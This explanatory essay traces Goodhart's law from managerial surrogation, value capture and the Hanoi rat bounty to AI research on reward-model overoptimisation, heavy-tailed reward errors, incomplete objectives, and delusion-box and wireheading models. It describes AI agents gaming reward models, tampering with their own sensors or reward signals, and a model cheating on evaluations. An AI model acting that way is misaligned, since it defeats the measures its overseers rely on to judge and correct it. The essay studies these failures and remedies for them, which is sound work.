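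In a survey, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the last month. The answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. Remembering last month's dates is easier than judging a whole life, so students who had just thought about their dates seem to have used them as an answer to the question about happiness.

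These students understood the question, so they had the target in mind, but they used something else to answer it. They had not come to value dating above everything else, and they would probably have agreed that friends, health and work matter too if anyone had mentioned them.

### Managers and their measures

Accounting researchers have studied a similar mistake in companies, which they call *surrogation*. Suppose a company's strategy is to keep its customers happy, and it measures their happiness with a survey. A manager surrogates if he starts to act as though the survey score were the customers' happiness. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, used Kahneman and Frederick's work to predict when people would surrogate. In two experiments, people surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several measures of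 the same aim. One plausible reason is that several measures can give conflicting results, which reminds people that none of them is the aim itself.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, then tested whether it helps to involve managers in the strategy. They found a benefit when managers took part in selecting the strategy but, to their surprise, none when managers only deliberated about it.

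A later experiment supports the finding about pay. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 online workers to act as managers. They read a short case and made decisions for a company with either a controlling or a flexible culture, and received either fixed pay or pay for performance. People on performance pay surrogated significantly more, but culture made no significant difference. With 80 people divided among four conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of culture. Participants also only read about the culture for a few minutes, which is a weak substitute for working in it.

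These experiments don't clearly show that people are making a mistake, because people whose pay depends on a survey score have a good reason to raise it even if they know exactly how it differs from customers' happiness. Akinyele counts it as surrogation when lecturers award higher marks towards the end of term so that students will rate their teaching well. But lecturers who do this deliberately may not be mistaken about how well they teach, and they may care only about keeping their jobs, not about teaching or ratings.

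Evidence from situations where pay does not depend on the measure is therefore more useful. *Surrogation*, a study of the roles of measurement and mental effort, found that having a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even without such pay. It also supported the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart. Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2022), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, report that less surrogation was associated with more brain activity and longer response times. This fits Kahneman and Frederick's view that people substitute one attribute for another when they don't stop to check, although people who take longer to answer may also differ in other ways.

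There is some evidence that people confuse a measure with what it measures, and that pay makes them more likely, for whatever reason, to act on the measure. The experiments don't show that anyone came to value a survey score for itself. A manager in an experiment has known the company for half an hour at most, which is little time to become attached to its metrics.

### Taking over an institution's measure

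People who live with a metric for years may be affected more deeply, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes in *Value Capture* (2024). Value capture happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a social setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning. For example, a woman who wants to be healthier buys a watch that counts her steps, and within a year she plans her days around the count. Nguyen's other examples include students and their grade averages, scholars and their citation counts, and people who post on social media to collect likes.

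One of his cases draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into rankings of American law schools. Schools are good for different things, such as training corporate lawyers or serving the local community. To choose between them, applicants would normally have to think about what they want from a legal education, but with a ranking they can skip this and go to the highest-ranked school that will take them.

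Nguyen thinks simplified values replace richer ones because they are clear, which makes decisions easier to reach and to justify to other people. A lecturer can report that her citations have doubled without further argument, but she would have to explain a claim that her work has become wiser.

Nguyen objects that people who adopt such a metric give up part of their autonomy, because they let others decide exactly what matters to them. Institutions need numbers that they can add up quickly and compare across many places, so their metrics leave out whatever matters in only a few. A step count, for example, measures a dancer and a hiker with a bad knee in the same way. People normally adjust their values as they find out what suits them, but in value capture, Nguyen says, they adopt ready-made ones.

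One criticism is that everybody gets their values from other people. Children learn what matters from their parents, and doctors learn it from their profession, but we don't usually call them captured. Adopting a simple goal from others may even be sensible. Someone who hasn't exercised for ten years will probably do better with a target of 8,000 steps than with a subtle idea of health.

Nguyen can accept this and reply that what matters is whether people can adjust a value after they adopt it. A daughter who learns kindness from her parents can later decide that kindness sometimes means telling people the truth. A student can't decide that her grade average should give more weight to difficult courses, because universities can use the average only if it means the same for everyone. This explains why metrics are riskier than a parent's ideals, but it doesn't show that adopting a metric is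 always bad. A ready-made value may fit some people well enough.

His book *The Score* (2026) keeps the idea that metrics lead people to outsource their values, and compares metrics with the scoring systems in games. A chess player may spend an hour trying as hard as she can to trap a king and then stop caring about kings until the next game. A score does little harm if people can stop caring about it afterwards, but employees can't easily do that with a performance target, because it still applies the next week.

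People who end up pursuing a metric instead of their original goal start out representing that goal in more detail than the metric does, but they may lose that detail. A woman who hasn't asked herself for years what she wanted from exercise may struggle to say more than "ten thousand steps".

### Using a proxy, mistaking it and valuing it

People can pay close attention to a proxy without valuing it. Suppose the watch counts steps by detecting arm movements, and a bumpy bus ride adds 2,000 steps to the count. Ines, Beth and Carol each bought the watch for their health, and each sees the same high total when she gets off the bus. Ines knows about the fault and subtracts 2,000. Beth is delighted until a friend explains the error, and then she is disappointed and goes for a walk. Carol hears the same explanation and decides to take the bus home as well.

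Ines uses the proxy knowingly, Beth mistakes it for the target, and Carol has come to value it for itself. Ines and Beth want to be healthy, and a high count that came from a bus ride doesn't satisfy that desire, although it pleased Beth. Only Carol's values have changed, because a high count now satisfies her desire, even one that came from the bus. The friend could correct Beth by telling her a fact about the watch, but Carol already knows all the facts and would have to start wanting something else.

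A person can move from Beth's position to Carol's without noticing. Someone who treats a step count as health for long enough may come to enjoy the number itself, as Mill's miser came to enjoy money. The change may also not happen at a definite moment, since people can value a number partly for itself and partly for what it indicates.

People who change their values tend to fall short by their old values and do better by their new ones, so judging them by either set doesn't show which is better. Carol's earlier self would see the change as a loss, because she used to care about something real and now cares about a sign of it, but that doesn't show that her earlier values were better. The fact that Carol now wants steps for their own sake doesn't make them worth wanting either. Moore accused Mill of overlooking this difference between what people desire and what is desirable.

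Mill judged these changes by their effects on general happiness. He thought life would be poor if people could take pleasure only in what they wanted at birth. By his standard, coming to love virtue for itself is a great gain, because someone who is honest only when it benefits them will sometimes have reason to lie. The love of money, power or fame is acceptable as long as it doesn't do more harm than good to people in general. People who aren't utilitarians can also agree that the worth of the new object matters.

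What happens to the original value also matters. Someone who takes up running for her health and comes to love running has added a value, and may be healthier for it. She loses something only if she keeps running on an injured ankle. A miser who goes cold rather than buy coal has given up the comfort he once wanted money for.

The mother in Allport's example gave up her original aims too. In the first year she looked after her child so that the neighbours would think well of her. Years later she is still looking after him, although the neighbours now think badly of her for it. She has failed by the standard she started with, but hardly anyone would advise her to go back to it.

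## Why optimising a proxy pulls it away from its target

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty scheme in Hanoi in 1902. French officials feared an outbreak of plague and offered rat catchers a reward for every dead rat. The catchers delivered more and more corpses, but the rat population underground seemed unaffected. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials asked for tails instead and offered everyone in the city 1 cent per tail. Residents handed in thousands. People then noticed living rats without tails, and some residents began to breed rats for the money. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the population surged.

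The officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats all along, and the residents wanted to be paid. Nobody had come to value rat tails for their own sake, as a miser values money. A proxy can therefore diverge from its target without anyone's values changing.

The economist Charles Goodhart similarly observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Marilyn Strathern later popularised the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong, since many measures remain good measures after becoming targets. To see which ones do, we need to know what makes a proxy diverge from its target.

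### Regulators, agents and pressure

John and colleagues think that one process explains the Hanoi bounty, teaching to the test, drug addiction and some animal signals. A *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. "Agent" has an unusually broad meaning here, because it covers anything that a regulator rewards or selects, with or without a mind. In Hanoi, the government was the regulator, the residents were the agents, a smaller rat population was the goal and the number of tails was the proxy. The account rests on three propositions:

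- A regulator with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it.
- Rewarding or selecting agents by the proxy creates a pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal.
- The two come apart when nothing in the system counteracts this pressure.

Regulators need proxies partly because they often can't observe whether their goals are being met. Hanoi could not count its rats continuously, and a count would not have shown whom to pay. Regulators also can't foresee everything that agents might do. And they have to choose between agents, which is easiest if they can rank them on a single scale.

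Optimising a proxy pulls it away from its target because there is usually more than one way to raise the proxy. When Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, residents could get a tail by killing a wild rat, by cutting off its tail and letting it go, or by breeding more rats. Only the first reduced the number of rats, and the last increased it. The bounty gave residents a reason to look for the easiest way to get tails. If killing wild rats had been the only way, the bounty might have worked.

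A proxy can be exploited without anyone intending to exploit it. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, so the newborns race for a place. One observer counted 18 newborn Virginia opossums competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that mothers in effect screen their young by speed, and that newborns have evolved exceptionally strong forearms in response. A weak newborn that has put its energy into its arms can then beat a healthier one.

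They apply the same idea to addiction. Dopamine is one of the brain's proxies for how valuable an action is. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens the habit of taking them even as the person's health gets worse. The "agents" here are patterns of brain activity that compete to be strengthened, and they can't deliberately cheat.

One commentary published alongside the article objected that people's rules of thumb also rely on proxies but don't fail because of feedback, perhaps because regulator and agent have the same goal in those cases. This seems to limit the account more than refute it, since John and colleagues expect pressure only where using the proxy has consequences for whatever produces it. Someone who takes an umbrella when the clouds are dark is using a proxy for rain, but doing so has no effect on the clouds.

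Another commentary denied that the marsupial race is a failure, and made the same argument about runaway sexual selection, in which a display such as a peacock's tail grows more extreme because mates prefer it. The marsupial objection is a good one, because strong forearms may be just what a newborn opossum needs, in which case the race selects the right newborns. Whether the race fails depends on what it is for, and biologists may be no more able to settle that than they were for the frog. John and colleagues accept that nobody can call something a proxy failure without first attributing a goal to the system. The goal is easier to identify in the Hanoi case, because the officials could say what they wanted.

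### Four mechanisms

John and colleagues describe a pressure but offer no general mathematical model of it. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had already divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy is an imperfect guide to the target. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

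Suppose a coach scores candidates in a trial. Each candidate's real ability, *U*, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is *M* = *U* + error, where the error has the same distribution and is independent of ability. The coach picks the candidate with the highest score.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
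| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Ability and luck vary equally, so on average half of a high score is ability and half is luck. Winning a bigger trial takes more of both, so as the coach tests more people, the gap between the winner's score and ability grows. The coach will be disappointed in the player, but was still right to hold the bigger trial because the winner's ability also grows.

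Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this kind of case benign. They prove that when the target and the error are both normally distributed and the target varies more, pushing the proxy higher raises the expected target without limit. But among the highest scores, the correlation between proxy and target shrinks towards zero. So the trial is good at finding someone from the top of the field but nearly useless for ranking the last few finalists.

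*Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since one can correct for it with Bayes' rule. In the coach's case, the correction halves every score. This keeps the coach from expecting too much of the winner, but it changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose Ana scores 4 in a trial with an error variance of 1, and Ben scores 5 in a sloppier trial with an error variance of 4. The best estimate of ability is 4/2 = 2 for Ana and 5/5 = 1 for Ben, so the coach should choose Ana.

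In extremal Goodhart, optimisation takes the proxy outside the range in which it was a good guide. Suppose a farmer measures how well a field is doing by *x*, the number of sacks of fertiliser it gets. The proxy is *M* = *x*, and the real benefit to the crop is *U* = *x* − *x*²/20.

| Sacks (proxy) | Benefit to the crop (target) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 30 | −15 |

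A farmer who has tried only one or two sacks will think that each sack adds nearly one unit of benefit. That is roughly right at first, but the benefit peaks at 10 sacks, and 30 sacks leave the crop much worse off than none. Luck plays no part in this example, so halving the score would not help. The farmer needs to know that the benefit curve bends, which the early results hardly show.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the target are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers from a language model. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a program trained to predict quality may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting answers by those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

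In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal manipulates the proxy. John and colleagues report that the Lincoln Electric company once paid its typists for each keystroke, and that typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. The Hanoi rat breeders did much the same thing. An adversary makes the other mechanisms worse, because a person who profits from the gap between proxy and target will look for ways to widen it.

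### Rare but enormous errors

The coach's trial turned out well partly because normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Suppose instead that a fault in the scoring machine adds between 100 and 10,000 points to the score of one candidate in 1,000, chosen at random. Everyone else's score has the usual small error.

| Candidates | Chance that nobody triggers the fault | Winner's expected ability |
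|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | about 0 |

With 100 candidates, the fault rarely matters. With 10,000, about ten people trigger it, and the winner is whoever got the largest bonus. That person is no more able than someone chosen at random. Searching through more candidates first improved the result and then erased the improvement, although the fault was just as common throughout.

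Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is enormous, rather than both being fairly large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of the faulty trial's result. If the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, choosing options with ever higher proxy scores eventually gives an average target value no better than random choice would. If the error has a light enough tail and the target has no upper limit, the average target value grows without limit, as in the coach's original trial.

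The target can have a heavy tail too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error's tail is heavier than the target's, options near the top of the ranking tend to be worse the higher they score.

These results depend on how the error relates to the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the two are independent and construct a case in which large errors occur mainly where the target is low. In one version of their example, the target averages 1 across all options but only about 1/400 among those with a proxy score above 20. Selecting for a high proxy score is then worse than choosing at random, because it favours bad options. In this example, the target falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a light tail doesn't guarantee safety if the error and the target are linked.

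Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in how companies train language models. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, this training also penalises the language model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave almost as before, but once in 100,000 answers produce one that scores a million. Its average score would rise by about 10 while its answers in general got no better. The penalty would be tiny, because with a heavy tail such answers were not so rare before this training.

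Kwa and colleagues prove that such behaviour is possible, but not that training would find it, and they think another outcome is more likely. They also tested two reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. In one test, they searched for text that a model called Starling would score extremely highly. The best text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it even one time in 100 would incur a large penalty, and would raise the average score by only two or three hundredths of a point. These results are reassuring about those two models, but both were small by current standards, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of the target.

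### Leaving something out

A proxy can also be perfectly accurate about part of what someone wants but leave out the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine optimises such a proxy. It describes the world as a list of attributes, each of which people would like more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point getting more of one attribute means having less of another. The machine's goal covers only some of the attributes and never changes, and the machine pursues it as far as it can.

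One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The first two are easier to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise those. The limit is that the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose that the system starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and wellbeing:

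| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End, if the others can fall to 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| End, if the others can't fall below 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |

At first the system works as its designers hoped, and the true total rises from 16 to 20. After that, the total falls because each further gain in revenue and engagement is smaller than the loss it causes in diversity and wellbeing. The system uses up whatever the proxy omits because doing so leaves more resources for what the proxy measures.

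Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. They also prove that people can end up arbitrarily badly off, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For this second result they also assume, roughly, that gains in other attributes can't make up for an unlimited loss of any one attribute.

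The last row of the table shows why the proviso matters. If something prevents diversity and wellbeing from falling below 3, the system ends at 18.8, better than where it started. So the theorem doesn't imply that every incomplete goal does harm. It also doesn't apply if the omitted attribute doesn't compete with the others for resources, or if the designers change the goal along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard changing the goal as a remedy and show that it can lead to better results.

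Another limitation is that many proxies don't completely ignore any attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports this objection from Neth, who thinks proxies that respond to every attribute in a simplified way deserve study too. Following this suggestion, the paper considers an agent that cares about everything people care about but makes different trade-offs.

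Suppose that people value *a* twice as much as *b*, so their total is 2*a* + *b*, while the agent maximises *a* + 2*b*. If *a* and *b* can add up to at most 10, people would choose 10 of *a* and none of *b*, for a total of 20. The agent chooses 10 of *b* and none of *a*, which people value at 10, half of what they could have had. If the limit is instead that *a*² + *b*² can't exceed 100, the same agent chooses a mixture that people value at 17.9, a fifth less than the best possible total of 22.4.

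Cross and colleagues prove that how bad the outcome can be depends on the *frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If people would hate some state on the frontier, some agent that cares about all the right attributes would aim for it. In their restaurant example, the managers care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. An agent that cares about both might still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

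### Small mistakes and powerful optimisers

Cross and colleagues show that whether a proxy with only a few errors is safe depends on what those errors are. For example, two trains approach a junction, and an agent controls a switch for each. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
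| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings and will choose the crash. With 20 switches, there are over a million settings, and an agent could be right about all but one of them and still choose the worst. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a goal that misvalues a single state can lead to the worst outcome. If people regard many states as perfect, the agent has to be wrong about more states. In a continuous version of the model, disastrous goals exist however strict the test, because a goal can agree with people's values everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst state.

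The result shows that a goal can pass a strict test and still be disastrous, but not how often this would happen, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They built their continuous example for the proof and don't consider it natural. A designer who makes random mistakes on one setting in a million would have to be very unlucky to misjudge the worst setting and rate it above all the rest. Still, a low error rate doesn't guarantee a good outcome under strong optimisation, because an optimiser picks the settings where the proxy is highest, and these may be the ones where the proxy is wrong.

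In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show that catastrophe is not just possible but hard to avoid when an agent that understands its environment very well maximises a proxy defined over outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than some threshold between two cases. In the first, a robot with an untrained control program falls over, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a very capable robot pursues an arbitrary goal and rearranges the world to suit it, which would probably be terrible.

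Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences, in bits, that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. It depends on two quantities. One is the chance, *p*, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. If this chance is small, the proxy has to cover many acceptable outcomes, since most of them will turn out to be unavailable. The other is how much worse the pursuit of an arbitrary goal is than the safety threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and that an arbitrary goal leads to about 0.01. (Strictly, this figure also includes an allowance for how much the results vary.) The minimum is then

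(1/*p*) × [0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99)], or about 2.3/*p* bits.

If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is achievable, since it is less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures because they suppose that identifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured these quantities, so we can't use the theorem to work out how great the danger is, only what it depends on.

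It also relies on the strong assumption that knowing the worth of one outcome gives no information about the worth of any other. People do generalise, so someone who knows that a fire in the kitchen is bad can infer that a fire in the bedroom is bad too. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal worth, and argue that the number of bits may still be huge, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation for later work. Both versions also assume that the designer sets the goal once and never revises it.

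The third result, called Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. If the agent starts from harmless behaviour and a penalty keeps it from moving far from there, even a proxy with very little information can improve on that behaviour, provided that some harmless options are better than others. The farmer who adds a few sacks of fertiliser and stops is in this position. But the theorem shows only that some suitable proxy and limit exist, so the farmer can't use it to decide whether to stop at 5, 10 or 25 sacks.

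### What measurements show

Gao and colleagues looked for the turning point experimentally. People's judgements are expensive to collect, so they used one reward model as a stand-in for the true target. They trained other reward models to imitate it and optimised language models against the imitations. According to Kwa and colleagues' summary, performance on the true target starts to decline if the language model drifts too far during training from where it began. The fertiliser example has the same rise and fall, but its equation was chosen to produce that pattern, whereas this result came from actual training.

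However, the experiment is from 2022, and Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their findings might not hold for more capable systems, and later systems are capable enough to test this.

A model that manipulates its scores also makes them harder to interpret. Suppose evaluators measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and want to find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. From the same attempts, they might get 10 hours if they count cheating as failure and 200 hours if they count every passing score as success.

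These numbers are invented, but models such as o3 really have tried to cheat on tests. A company that used raw scores to choose between models might select the one that is better at cheating.

### When a proxy stays good

A proxy is safest when the only practical way to raise it is to raise the target, but even a proxy that seems firmly tied to its target may stop tracking it once there is another way to raise it. Biologists use the term *index signals* for animal signals that are hard to fake because they are causally tied to the quality they indicate. For example, many female fish and birds prefer males with red, orange or yellow colouring, which comes from pigments called carotenoids and may indicate good health. But John and colleagues report that some male fish have evolved other pigments, possibly ones that take fewer resources, and that the structure of some male birds' feathers makes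 them look more colourful without extra pigment.

A proxy can also rise a great deal without becoming less informative. If teachers add ten points to every pupil's mark, the pupils have learned nothing more, but their ranking stays the same. An employer can still use the marks to rank applicants from that school, though one who required a mark of 70 now has to require 80 to keep the same standard.

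Weaker rewards also help. Economists have asked why so many companies pay fixed wages instead of paying for measured performance. Their answer, according to John and colleagues, is that the more room there is to distort a measure, the less pay should depend on it. A typist on a fixed wage has no reason to spend lunch tapping a key, but also has less reason to type quickly. The right strength of reward depends on how much useful effort it produces before the harm from distortion outweighs the benefit.

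It also matters whether the regulator suffers when the proxy fails. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may lose money and either change its methods or go bankrupt. John and colleagues think this is why proxy failure can last longer in institutions that don't face such losses. They repeat a story, probably invented, about a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and one gigantic nail when they rewarded it for weight. But a market only selects for profit, which is itself a proxy for whether a company does people any good, and a factory can be profitable while it pollutes a river.

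Finally, someone can check the target with a measure that nobody has an incentive to distort. Suppose the officials in Hanoi had set traps in the same ten sewers each month and paid nobody for the rats they caught. This count would also have been a rough proxy, because it covered only part of the city, but no resident could have earned money by changing it. If the tails had kept arriving and the traps had stayed just as full, the officials could have stopped paying before it became profitable to build a rat farm.

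## Whether representing the target prevents the divergence

The officials in Hanoi knew what a rat was and wanted fewer of them, but they paid residents for each tail. The officials' understanding of the target did not stop residents from looking for the easiest way to get tails. Someone who chooses their own actions seems better placed to avoid this problem, because they can judge each plan by its expected effect on the target.

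### Two ways to score a plan

Suppose the baby is crying and a parent is considering two plans. The parent predicts what each would do for the child's wellbeing and for the quiet in the kitchen, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Plan | Predicted wellbeing | Predicted quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Go upstairs and comfort the child | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Switch the monitor off | 0.3 | 1.0 |

A parent who scores plans by wellbeing goes upstairs, because that plan scores 0.9 and switching the monitor off scores 0.3. If the parent scores plans by quiet instead, switching the monitor off scores 1.0 and going upstairs scores 0.9, so the parent switches it off. Only in this second case does the parent have a reason to tamper with the signal.

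Both parents can believe everything in the table. The second may know that the child will be miserable with nobody listening, and so represent her wellbeing as accurately as the first does. The first parent avoids this mistake by using that representation to choose, as the first of Soares's two stamp-collecting robots does. An agent like the parrot, which cannot distinguish a well child from a sick one, could not score plans this way. So to avoid the mistake this way, an agent has to represent the target and also use that representation to choose.

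### The delusion box

Computer scientists have studied the same choice mathematically. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a *delusion box* that sits between an agent's senses and the world. The agent can program it to turn any observation into any other. They consider four agents that each want something different:

- A reinforcement-learning agent wants as much reward as possible, and the reward is part of what it observes. It sets the box to show the maximum.
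- A goal-seeking agent wants to make certain observations as soon as possible. It has the box produce them at once.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly, so it has the box show something easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It would learn little from a display that it had programmed itself, so it doesn't keep using the box.

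The reinforcement-learning agent must first be fairly confident that the box exists. Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the box, at the latest, once its probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it expects without the box and the maximum reward is 1. This threshold is 67 percent if *r* is 0.5 and rises to 91 percent if *r* is 0.9, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain.

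They conclude that the first three agents care only about "some inner value" and not about the environment. But they defined those agents' goals in terms of observations from the start. Even the goal-seeking agent aims only for observations, such as the sights and sounds that usually accompany a healthy child, and not for the child to be healthy. The argument therefore doesn't show what an agent with a goal in the outside world would do.

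### Basing utility on a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes giving agents such a goal in two steps. The agent first uses its observations and actions to infer a model of its environment, then computes utility from the state of the model. Hibbard thinks people already do something like this. For example, his dogs are out of sight in the kitchen and he can't hear them, so he believes they are resting and judges that they are reasonably happy. If he watches a film, he will use the false observations it gives him to update his picture of a make-believe world, not his picture of the dogs.

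In one of his examples, the agent has to guess the state of something that works like a lamp. The lamp is set to on or off at random every fourth step and otherwise stays as it is. The agent earns 1 point whenever the guess it made a step earlier matches the lamp. If it watches the lamp, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to control what it sees, it loses track of the lamp and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. An agent that wanted its guesses to match what it sees would use the box, because it could then make every guess match and average 1.

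Hibbard gets the same result in an example where the agent never observes the target and has to infer it, as a parent has to infer a child's wellbeing.

The agent avoids the box because it needs information. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would place no value on further observations. Such an agent has no reason to keep its monitor on, but it has no reason to fool itself either. Hibbard acknowledges that he gives examples rather than a proof about a broad class of agents.

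Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate a more general argument with a chess program that could alter its sensors to report a win every time. They prove that an agent has no incentive to tamper in this way if its utility depends only on features of the world other than distortions of its signal.

To be safe from the proxy, an agent has to value the right part of the world, because sensors are part of the world too. Suppose a parent wants the monitor in the kitchen to be silent. The parent can accurately represent this fact about an object outside their head, but will still switch the monitor off. Everitt and Hutter construct a similar case, in which an agent fools itself even though its utility depends on the state of the world, because that utility equals whatever its tampered reward signal reads.

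### An agent that is still learning what to value

The parent knows that the child matters, but a new night nurse who wants to do whatever the parents value may not know whether they care more about the child or about a quiet house. She plans to learn this from how pleased they seem each morning. If quiet is easier to provide than good care, she has a reason to influence the evidence, for example by telling them only about the quiet hours and taking their relief as evidence that they want quiet.

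Everitt and Hutter show that an agent that learns its goal from a reward signal can have an incentive to tamper with that signal, and they propose a rule to remove the incentive. Before taking an action, the agent predicts the reward it will observe in two ways. One prediction uses everything the agent knows, including any tampering. The other uses only its current beliefs about what is valuable and assumes the signal is accurate. The agent may take the action only if the two predictions agree.

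Suppose a chess program can receive a reward of −1, 0 or 1 and has no idea which positions count as wins. If it jams its sensor at 1, it will predict a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about chess give that reward only a one in three chance. The rule forbids jamming the sensor because these predictions disagree. The program can still learn, because it can't be certain what reward a working sensor will show. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change one's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing some should. Jamming the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's face.

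The paper proves that an agent that follows the rule chooses as if it were maximising value according to its current beliefs about what is valuable. But the proof covers only one action and one reward, not repeated choices like those of a nurse who works every night. It also requires the two predictions to agree whenever the signal is honest, and the paper leaves open how to guarantee that.

### Searching for the plan that looks best

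An agent that scores plans by wellbeing still has to use its own estimate of wellbeing, which may be wrong. Suppose the parent has noticed that sleeping children are usually well, knows little about medicine, and has a strong sedative in the bathroom cabinet. The parent predicts that giving the child the sedative would lead to a wellbeing of 0.95, but the real figure is 0.1.

A parent who considers only comforting the child or switching off the monitor will never encounter this error. One who considers every object in the house will find the sedative and prefer it, because 0.95 is more than 0.9. This parent isn't deceiving themself and would be horrified to learn the truth. But the estimate is also a proxy for the child's wellbeing, so searching for the plan with the highest estimate can make it diverge from that wellbeing through the same four mechanisms as any other proxy.

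Doubt offers some protection. If the parent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the sedative would leave the child at 0.1, its expected value falls to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78, and comforting her is once again the better choice. But this works only for errors that the parent suspects, and a wide search tends to favour plans that the agent is both too optimistic and too sure about.

A wrong model can be dangerous even without a wide search. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. His mistake is bad luck, whereas the parent who searches the whole house makes a bad mistake more likely by searching.

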